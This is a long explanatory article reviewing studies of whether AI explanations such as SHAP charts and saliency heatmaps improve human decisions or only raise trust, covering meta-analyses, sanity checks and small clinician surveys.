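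Another comparison asks whether the person is contributing anything. If H is the accuracy of the human alone, A that of the AI alone and T that of the human using the AI, then there are two possible gains:

$$\text{gain over the human}=T-H$$

$$\text{gain over the better of the two}=T-\max(H,A)$$

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the difference with two tasks from an earlier study, which used the same experimental design for both:

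| | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Gain over the human | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people more with the hotel reviews than with the birds, but they would have done even better on the reviews by accepting its answer every time. With the birds, people and the AI together did better than either did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) call this complementary performance in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*

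Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the human and the team. In that situation, simply following the AI more often improves people's decisions. A company that cared only about accuracy could improve it more by leaving the decision to the AI.

In experiments on three tasks where the AI was about as accurate as the participants, people and the AI performed better together than either did alone. Explanations did not increase this gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The tasks involved written text, such as book and beer reviews, so the experiments did not test SHAP charts of patient records or purchases.

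Some of the charts in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), came from SHAP. Members of the public predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Most of the 283 participants also saw feature importance shown as highlighting, text or a bar chart. Participants' average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, which roughly matched but did not beat the AI's 73% (11 of 15 cases). These averages include people who saw no explanation, so the advice alone may have produced the whole gain.

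Many participants hardly read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who were shown that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read further.

### Pooled analyses

Pooling many experiments makes a small benefit easier to detect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles on explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 on people working with any kind of AI. Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI.

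All three express results in standard deviations so they can combine different tasks. A positive number means the group named first did better.

| | Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Human with explained AI and human alone | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Human with explained AI and human with unexplained AI | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
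| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Human with AI and human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Human with AI and the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Human with AI and human alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Human with AI and the better of the two alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The difference of 0.07 is the best guide to what explanations add. It means a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52% of the time, and even this tiny advantage may be due to chance. But Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in another study could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations may help considerably in some settings and do considerable harm in others.

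Their nine articles covered many kinds of explanation, including highlighted words, similar examples and plain confidence scores, so the pooled figure is not an estimate for SHAP. One of them, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), used if-then rules and found that an AI's predictions tended to help people but the explanations did not.

A newer analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covered three times as many articles. Haag compared AI advice with and without explanations, using data from 7,706 participants, and found that explanations added only small gains. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be even smaller. Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation, comparing feature attributions (the category that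 includes SHAP), counterfactuals and examples.

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations had no significant effect on how well people performed with AI, and they suggested that researchers put less effort into studying them. Whether the human or the AI was better at the task mattered more. Working together gave a gain of 0.46 over the human alone when humans were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. That would limit how much a SHAP chart can help someone who lacks this knowledge.

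Their 2026 analysis was more favourable, finding larger gains over the unaided human in experiments where the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). But this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as having a better AI. The analysis also left out simple predictive models, which SHAP charts often explain. A chatbot's explanation can contain facts or reasoning that help a person solve the problem, whereas a SHAP chart only shows how much each detail the person can already see contributed to the prediction.

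Reviews that count studies instead of pooling their results can give a more favorable impression. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* includes 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits, such as easier interpretation or better diagnoses, and 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance. Some reported both. Easier interpretation counts as a benefit here even if it doesn't change the doctor's decision.

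## Why can trust rise while decisions do not improve?

Explanations often raise reported trust, yet in pooled experiments they barely improve people's decisions. Four mechanisms could produce this gap. Users may misread the chart or heatmap. They may read it correctly but assume that a reasonable-looking explanation matches what the model computed. An explanation may reassure them regardless of its content. Even a faithful explanation that the user understands may not show that the output is wrong. More than one of these mechanisms can affect the same person at once.

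### Misreading the chart

Data scientists should be better at reading SHAP charts than almost anyone. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work. They then built six such problems into an exercise with American census records from 1994, and watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Five participants had SHAP charts, and the other six had charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and so can be plotted directly, without a post-hoc method.

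For one of the problems, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. The model learned that being 38 goes with a high income, and the charts showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike, even though the researchers counted any hint of confusion or suspicion. One SHAP user checked it with a statistical test on the same faulty data, concluded "All's good!" and reported a confidence of 7 out of 7. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

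Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Each saw SHAP or GAM charts, had access to a tutorial, and described what the axes meant. These were their descriptions of the score axis in charts of single cases, the kind a doctor or fraud analyst would use:

| Description of the score axis | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% |
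| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% |

Many respondents thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers. The percentages combine SHAP and GAM charts, but SHAP users did significantly worse on questions about reading the charts. About two thirds of all respondents still rated the model as ready for use.

Roughly half of the respondents saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents were significantly less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the charts' content altogether. But they found the explanations about as reasonable, and the model about as ready for use, as the others did.

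People may be able to use a SHAP chart without knowing how to define its axis. A cardiologist who knows only that longer bars mark more important features could still notice when the top feature makes no sense. Better training might also help. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of ten machine learning practitioners successfully used a different explanation tool, although they struggled with some of the statistics behind it, and the researchers stressed the value of good tutorials. However, the participants in Kaur and colleagues' survey also had tutorials.

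The study is strong evidence that misreading is common, and clinicians without training in machine learning probably misread these charts at least as often. It is weaker evidence that misreading raises trust, because nobody assessed the model without charts. Respondents who read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the model, even after the researchers controlled for experience. This result fits the idea that misreading leads to misplaced trust, but Kaur and colleagues had not planned the analysis.

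### Taking a plausible explanation for a faithful one

Someone who reads a heatmap correctly learns where the AI found evidence, but has to guess what that evidence was. Chanda and colleagues describe how a dermatologist might do this. When the heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole, the dermatologist looks there, finds a feature typical of melanoma, and assumes that the AI used it too. But the AI may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area, in which case the dermatologist has credited it with a good reason for the diagnosis that was actually their own.

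Chanda and colleagues argued this without testing it, but an earlier experiment supports part of their argument. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier's predictions with explanations that made more or less sense to a human. How meaningful the explanations looked affected how accurate people thought the classifier was, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. When the explanations looked weak, people significantly underestimated its accuracy. The apparent quality of explanations can therefore lower trust in a good model as well as raise trust in a bad one.

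### Testing heatmaps with random weights and labels

A heatmap can look plausible even if it barely depends on the trained model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed.

For the model parameter randomisation test, the researchers drew a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the weights in its last layer with random numbers, and drew the heatmap again. They then worked backwards through the earlier layers until no learned weights were left, which took 17 stages in a large network that classifies photographs. At each stage they measured how similar the new heatmap was to the original.

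For the data randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled as a 7. They trained a network on these images until it gave the assigned label more than 95% of the time, which it could do only by memorising them. It did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method drew the same heatmap for a CT scan whether the network had been trained on true or random diagnoses, the heatmap could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

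Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the first test, the heatmaps from the two failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper variant that highlighted the stripes of the "tiger cat", multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by the detailed one from Guided Backpropagation. Much of its appealing detail may therefore have come from the photograph rather than from what the network had learned. An edge detector, which outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

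Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, its heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the class no longer matched those in the original. A person glancing at the picture could easily miss this change. Grad-CAM passed, but on one similarity measure its heatmaps for the photograph classifier stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

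The study did not test SHAP. A follow-up, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), found that heatmaps from LRP and most similar methods did not depend on the weights of later layers. Those layers turn the patterns a network has detected into a choice between classes, so a heatmap that does not depend on them is a poor guide to why the network chose one class over another.

### Criticism of the randomisation tests

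Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some methods had failed sanity checks because of the images used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so heatmaps for a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it. They designed tasks in which the right heatmap for a trained network would differ from a random network's. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted both halves for untrained networks but only the espresso for the trained one.

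A year later, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two other problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, two patterns of random dots never look alike, so a method that draws pure noise gets an excellent score for changing when the weights change. The tests therefore favour noisy methods. Second, randomising only the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers cannot use it, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

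Binder helped invent LRP, so he had a stake in the question, but both points are sound. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than gradient methods on a different test of faithfulness, in which they blurred the highlighted parts of an image and recorded how the network's output changed. The point about intact layers cannot explain why Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps persisted through the final stage of the original test, when no layer was intact, but Yona and Greenfeld's argument about the images might.

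Researchers still use randomisation tests but rely on them less. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes weight randomisation as one of many measures. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tries to explain why methods such as LRP look convincing and do well when researchers cover parts of an image, yet hardly respond to randomised weights. A checklist from July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, calls for at least one of the two randomisation tests and separate measures of faithfulness and stability. This is a sensible compromise because a heatmap can pass a randomisation test without being faithful, though failing one is still a reason for suspicion.

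These technical studies show that a good-looking heatmap can be unfaithful, but they involved no users or decisions. More faithful methods would not fully solve the problem. Grad-CAM passed the original tests, but explanations based partly on it hardly improved dermatologists' accuracy in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

### Persuasion by the mere presence of an explanation

People may also feel reassured by being given a reason, even an empty one. In a 1978 experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the person asking said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said only that they had to make copies.

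Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect in a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They asked 30 people with a background in computing to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and whose least favorite food was salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutrients, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

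| Participants, out of 10 | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Believed the app was trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The differences in trust are striking, but each group had only ten people, and Eiband and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. The explanations also had a little content. One group read that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that claim.

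Another experiment found the opposite effect on behaviour. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw an AI's answer with a bogus explanation, which was plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. Fewer of them followed the AI than in the group without explanations, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. People have strong opinions about songs, which may have made them harder to persuade.

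### Misleading explanations of a discriminatory model

In *How do I fool you?*, an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found that the content of an explanation had a very large effect. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The students most wanted it to consider previous jail time and missed court dates, and most wanted it to leave out race and gender. The researchers then deliberately built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail time and missed court dates.

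Next, they wrote three explanations of this model as lists of if-then rules. Each list gave the same prediction as the model in 97% to 99% of test cases. Even lists that did not mention race or gender could match the model this closely, because other details about a defendant are correlated with both. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

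| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too large to be explained by chance. The students trusted the model when they saw reasons they approved of, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Simply being given an explanation can't account for this, since students who saw race and gender in the rules trusted the model no more than those who saw how it really worked.

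The experiment shows that someone can deliberately mislead users with an explanation that matches nearly all of a model's predictions. It does not show how often explanations made in good faith mislead people. It also didn't test SHAP, LRP or Grad-CAM, and an unmanipulated SHAP chart of a model that relied on race would normally give race a score.

### Accurate but irrelevant details

A display can win undeserved trust even when everything in it is true. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026) reports an experiment with a model that predicted who would pass the American bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was still right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the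 time.

The 83 online participants each judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy. The third group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results, not the model's predictions for them. Showing those predictions would have made the pattern easier to spot.

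Participants with the full display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed 89.3% of its wrong predictions, compared with 75.3%. Average trust scores were 25.3 with the full display and 16.8 with the simplest one. With the simplest display, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, more than in either other group. Nobody in any group fully worked out what the model was doing.

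This experiment is better evidence than the nutrition study that more explanation can increase over-reliance, because the groups were larger and the researchers recorded people's decisions. But Correll and colleagues left out feature-importance scores because these would have revealed the bias. A SHAP chart with long bars for race and gender might well have reduced trust, as the honest list of rules did among the law students. The experiment gives reason to be wary of busy dashboards that happen to include a SHAP chart, but it is hardly evidence against the chart itself.

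Uninformative explanations can therefore raise trust, but they don't always. Irrelevant details have raised it, as did randomly highlighted words in an earlier experiment, but bogus explanations of Eurovision predictions made people less likely to follow the AI.

### Explanations contain little information about error

A user who avoids all these mistakes, reads the explanation correctly and rightly believes it is faithful still has to decide whether the output is correct. An attribution method divides up a wrong output in the same way as a right one, so the two explanations can look much the same. In a study of explanations written by language models, *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right ones.

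How much a user can learn from an explanation depends on how much more often right outputs have convincing explanations than wrong ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the odds that an output is right once its explanation has convinced the user:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{convincing})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

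In Labarta and colleagues' experiment with photographs, Grad-CAM heatmaps convinced participants that the classifier was correct in 78.4% of the cases it got right and 57.9% of those it got wrong. If a classifier is right in 80 of 100 cases, the odds that it is right in any one case are 4 to 1 before anyone sees a heatmap. A convincing heatmap raises those odds to 4 × 78.4/57.9, or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. An unconvincing one lowers them to 4 × 21.6/42.1, or about 2.1 to 1, a probability of 67%.

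The user should therefore accept the output after a convincing heatmap, and usually after an unconvincing one, unless they have their own answer that is more than 67% likely to be right. The heatmap usually changes the user's confidence without changing the best decision. If it raises their trust by much more than four points, the extra trust is unjustified. These figures are probably optimistic for a real user, because Labarta and colleagues' participants already knew what was in each photograph.

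Users can make better decisions when they can check the explanation against something independent, as the factory workers could with their picture of a faultless circuit board. Medical knowledge is not always enough for this check, as the JAMA experiment with biased models showed. Users who know enough to spot a model's error can often do so without an explanation. Explanations help most when users would struggle to find an answer themselves but can easily check one.

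Of the four mechanisms, this one has the firmest basis, because it follows from how attribution methods work and applies even to an ideal user. The size of the problem varies, however. If a model's errors come from one obvious clue, such as snow behind a wolf, its explanations for right and wrong outputs may look alike, but together they reveal that the model is unreliable. Researchers have to test each method on each task to find out how much the explanations for right and wrong outputs differ.

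### Lower trust and better debugging as successes

A good explanation of a bad model should lower trust in it. This happened with the LIME explanations of the wolf and husky classifier, and with the rules that showed law students that the bail model used race and gender. A study that counts only increases in trust as successes would record both results as failures. In both cases, though, people were judging a whole model with an obvious flaw. A doctor who has to act on one prediction from a model that is usually right has a harder task.

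Developers are in a better position than doctors to benefit from attributions because they can look at thousands of cases, compare them with the training data and retrain the model. A single odd chart can help them find a fault even if it does not show which predictions are wrong. One respondent in Kaur and colleagues' survey asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" The respondent was right to ask, because the ages had been altered. Respondents who raised such suspicions tended to argue against using the model.

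If a developer finds and fixes a fault this way, doctors may make better decisions without seeing a heatmap. Experiments that test a finished model with and without explanations cannot detect this benefit. The benefit could be considerable, but Kaur and colleagues provide only modest evidence for it. Their 11 data scientists missed more than half of the problems, although the researchers had asked a question about each one. Eight of the 11 recognised that explanations of 20 wrong predictions were not enough to show how to improve the model.

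Faithfulness matters even more for debugging than for a doctor's decision. If a method draws nearly the same heatmap for a trained network and one with random weights, a developer using it to look for a fault in the network could find only the edges in the photograph.

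## How much can a small interview or questionnaire study show?

A small study can uncover problems with an explanation, but it can't reliably show how many other experts would react the same way. Researchers often generalize from small studies anyway, and because few studies involve people, the opinions of a dozen doctors can have a lot of influence.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

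Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers with terms related to explainable AI in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user interview" or "human feedback" there. Three people scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested an explanation on people. That is 54% of the relevant papers they read, but only 0.7% of the 18,254.

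The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%, because Suh and colleagues counted every paper they had not read as having no human test. They searched for a word like "user" or "human" just before a word like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but did not include "study", so they could have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Peters and Carman (2023) used different search terms in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* and found 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022.

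Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which had evaluated explanations with users. Tests on people therefore seem uncommon rather than almost non-existent. Some papers don't need them, such as those that use an explanation method to investigate a scientific question.

Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Some relied on two or three experts. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, of which only six acknowledged the small sample as a limitation.

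### Two small studies of SHAP

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for abnormal heartbeats in recordings from wearable devices. SHAP gives each feature of a heartbeat a score, and a language model turns the highest scores into a short report. Twelve practising cardiologists read reports on normal and abnormal beats and responded to five statements.

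| Statement | Agreed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 |
| The SHAP report increases trust | 11 |
| It provides new clinical insights | 7 |
| I would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid | 9 |

Khalid and colleagues call these results exceptional and conclude that they directly address AI's "black box" problem. But later in the paper they acknowledge that the sample was small and that they measured opinions, not the effect on diagnoses.

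The other study, *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi, 2026), is even smaller. Five clinicians at one institution rated their agreement with seven statements about SHAP charts, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The charts explained a model that classifies whether a patient's diabetes is in remission after weight-loss surgery. Average ratings ranged from 3.6, for how easy the summary chart was to understand, to 4.6, for how well the features fitted clinical knowledge.

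In the study by Algeffari and colleagues, five clinicians rated a statement about trusting the model when it came with SHAP explanations. Their answers averaged 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which means one clinician answered 3, three answered 4 and one answered 5. If the clinician who answered 5 had answered 2, the average would have been 3.4. Algeffari and colleagues sensibly describe the results as hypothesis-generating. Peters and Carman excluded studies with five or fewer participants from their review because they considered such samples too small to be valid.

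The high score for clinical knowledge is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model's inputs included the patient's current HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar that is part of the definition of remission. A chart that shows HbA1c as important will look sensible to a clinician, even though the model was given part of what it was meant to predict. Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, but a plausibility rating could not have revealed it.

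### What a larger sample would fix

Chance alone leaves considerable doubt about what 11 out of 12 means. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true percentages that are reasonably compatible with a result:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share who agreed (11/12), n is the number of people (12), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 64.6% to 98.5%. Khalid and colleagues used a more cautious method and got 61.5% to 99.8%. Both calculations assume that the 12 were a random sample of cardiologists, which volunteers rarely are.

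If 110 out of 120 cardiologists had agreed, the interval would shrink to between 85.3% and 95.4%. This would be a precise estimate of how many cardiologists agree with the statement "The SHAP report increases trust", but it still would not show that the report had increased their trust, because nobody rated the predictions without it. They might have trusted a prediction labelled 98% confident just as much on its own. They might also have been responding to the language model's fluent clinical prose rather than SHAP's scores. To find out, the researchers would have needed to show some cardiologists only the prediction and others a written report that did not use SHAP.

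A larger study, of 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan, has the same problem. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six months in which managers drew up shifts by hand with six months in which they used an AI system that included SHAP explanations. Nurses' trust in AI recommendations rose from 2.8 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

The system also met 88% of the nurses' shift preferences, up from 72%, and new nurses stopped getting more than their share of night shifts. These improvements are a good reason to trust the system, even without SHAP. The first rating also came from the period of manual scheduling, when nurses had no recommendations from this system to judge.

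In the survey, 111 of the 156 nurses said that SHAP explanations had increased their trust, although only 82 looked at them regularly. Nurses who looked more often were more satisfied (the correlation was 0.456). But Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may be more inclined to look, and that a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

### Participants who want to be helpful

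Suh and colleagues note that experts who are not already working on the tool are hard to find, and that many papers don't disclose how participants were connected to the researchers. A colleague who helped choose the features in a chart will probably find it clear, and may not want to criticise it. At BMW, for example, staff who judged the explanations had also helped shape the system.

Even participants who don't know the interviewer often want to please them. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this in 450 short interviews with rickshaw drivers and university students in Bangalore. In one experiment, the interviewer played the same video on two identical phones and said that one of them used "my new player". Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's phone as the other one, and about five times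 as likely when the interviewer was foreign and needed a translator. They favoured the interviewer's video even when the researchers had made it obviously worse.

These numbers don't apply directly to medicine. A cardiologist has less reason than a rickshaw driver to defer to a visiting researcher, and some participants try to prove the researcher wrong. But the clinicians in a SHAP study usually know which tool the researchers hope will succeed, and they lose nothing by agreeing. Novelty may add to the effect. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) found that labelling a device "new" changed people's judgements and preferences more than their performance.

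The wording of questions can make this worse. All five statements in the cardiologists' survey and all seven in the diabetes survey were favourable to the explanations, so anyone who tends to agree with statements would have raised every score. Suh and colleagues found cruder examples, such as asking people whether they thought an explanation was explainable, or whether they preferred it to one with grammatical errors. A fairer study would ask one group how much they trust a prediction without an explanation, ask another group the same question with one, and compare the answers.

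Even when questions about trust are neutral, the answers can be hard to interpret. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants which features were relevant to the model, a question with a correct answer.

### Easy cases and untested understanding

Khalid and colleagues' paper shows two examples of the reports the cardiologists read. One covers a textbook normal heartbeat and the other a clearly abnormal one, and the model was right about both. In the main test, however, the model missed 7.5% of abnormal beats, and about 7% of the beats it flagged as abnormal were normal. The survey can't show whether a fluent report would have made these wrong predictions convincing too.

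Neither survey tested whether clinicians understood the explanations. Two of the five clinicians in the diabetes study said the summary chart needed more explanation. An endocrinologist warned that colleagues without training in data science might mistake the size of a SHAP score for the size of a clinical effect.

The people who make the charts can also misread them. For one patient, Algeffari and colleagues list "persisting hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar) as a factor that lowered the model's predicted chance of remission. But the patient's HbA1c was 5.5%, well below their 6.5% limit for remission. Readers who see a bar pointing away from remission can easily think of a medical reason for it, even one that is inconsistent with the number beside the bar.

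Asking users whether they understand a system is a poor substitute for testing whether they do. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) describes an analysis of 97 user studies, which concluded that explanations make users believe they understand a system but that the effect on trust is unclear. Shia and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they recorded how often nurses viewed the SHAP explanations but not whether the nurses interpreted them correctly.

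### Counting mentions as votes

Interviewers often report how many people raised a topic. In the study by Shia and colleagues, who also interviewed 24 nurses, 11 mentioned frustration when the system overrode their preferences. That doesn't show that 46% of nurses are frustrated, because people in a loosely structured interview talk about what comes to mind. Some of the other 13 might have agreed if the interviewer had asked them directly.

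Counts are more meaningful when everyone answers the same question, as when the German cardiologists and their colleagues ranked three explanations. They also help readers see whether a memorable quotation reflects a common view or one person's. But they describe only the people who took part, and a different dozen might have answered differently.

### What ten people can show

Small studies are also bad at proving that an explanation has no effect. Suppose researchers test each participant with and without explanations and compare the results. The number of people they need is approximately

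$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}+1.92$$

where d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. The last term is a correction for small samples. If d is 1, the formula gives 9.8, so ten people are enough only when the effect is about one standard deviation.

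| True effect, in standard deviations | People needed if each works both with and without explanations | People needed in total for two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 128 |
| 0.2 | about 200 | about 790 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because one uses the standard deviation of people's changes and the other uses the standard deviation of their scores. If people's scores differ widely but change by similar amounts, testing everyone both ways saves even more participants than the table suggests.

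An effect of one standard deviation is very large, and most explanations are unlikely to have one. A study with ten people has only about a 29% chance of detecting an effect half that size. Judging by its published results, the experiment in which ten people estimated the age of a fetus could reliably have detected an improvement from explanations only if it averaged at least about 4.5 days, three times the improvement observed.

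Significant results from such small studies can also mislead. With ten people, the average change has to reach about 0.72 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, any significant improvement will be at least 2.4 times the true effect. Journals and readers tend to pay more attention to significant results, so small published studies together can make explanations look much more effective than they are.

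Researchers could avoid much of this trouble by planning the sample size in advance, but few do. Of the 126 quantitative studies that Peters and Carman reviewed, 111 reported no power calculation. A recent exception is *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how well people understand explanations. Its researchers calculated that they needed 318 people in six groups to detect a medium-sized effect, and recruited 320 online. They paid each participant $6.10, about $2,000 in total. Doctors' time costs far more, which helps explain why studies with doctors are usually smaller.

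### When trust and performance point in different directions

A large, neutral questionnaire with a proper comparison group would estimate reported trust well, but it might still point to the wrong explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 102 online participants to judge from photographs of 24 meals whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. Eighteen worked alone, 19 saw answers from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time, and 65 saw its answers with explanations.

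For half of the meals, the explanation was a list of ingredients that the AI had recognised, and for the rest it was four photographs of similar meals. The experiment directly tests whether ratings predict performance, although neither kind of explanation is an attribution method.

| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Chosen as the more trustworthy | 65% | 35% |
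| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

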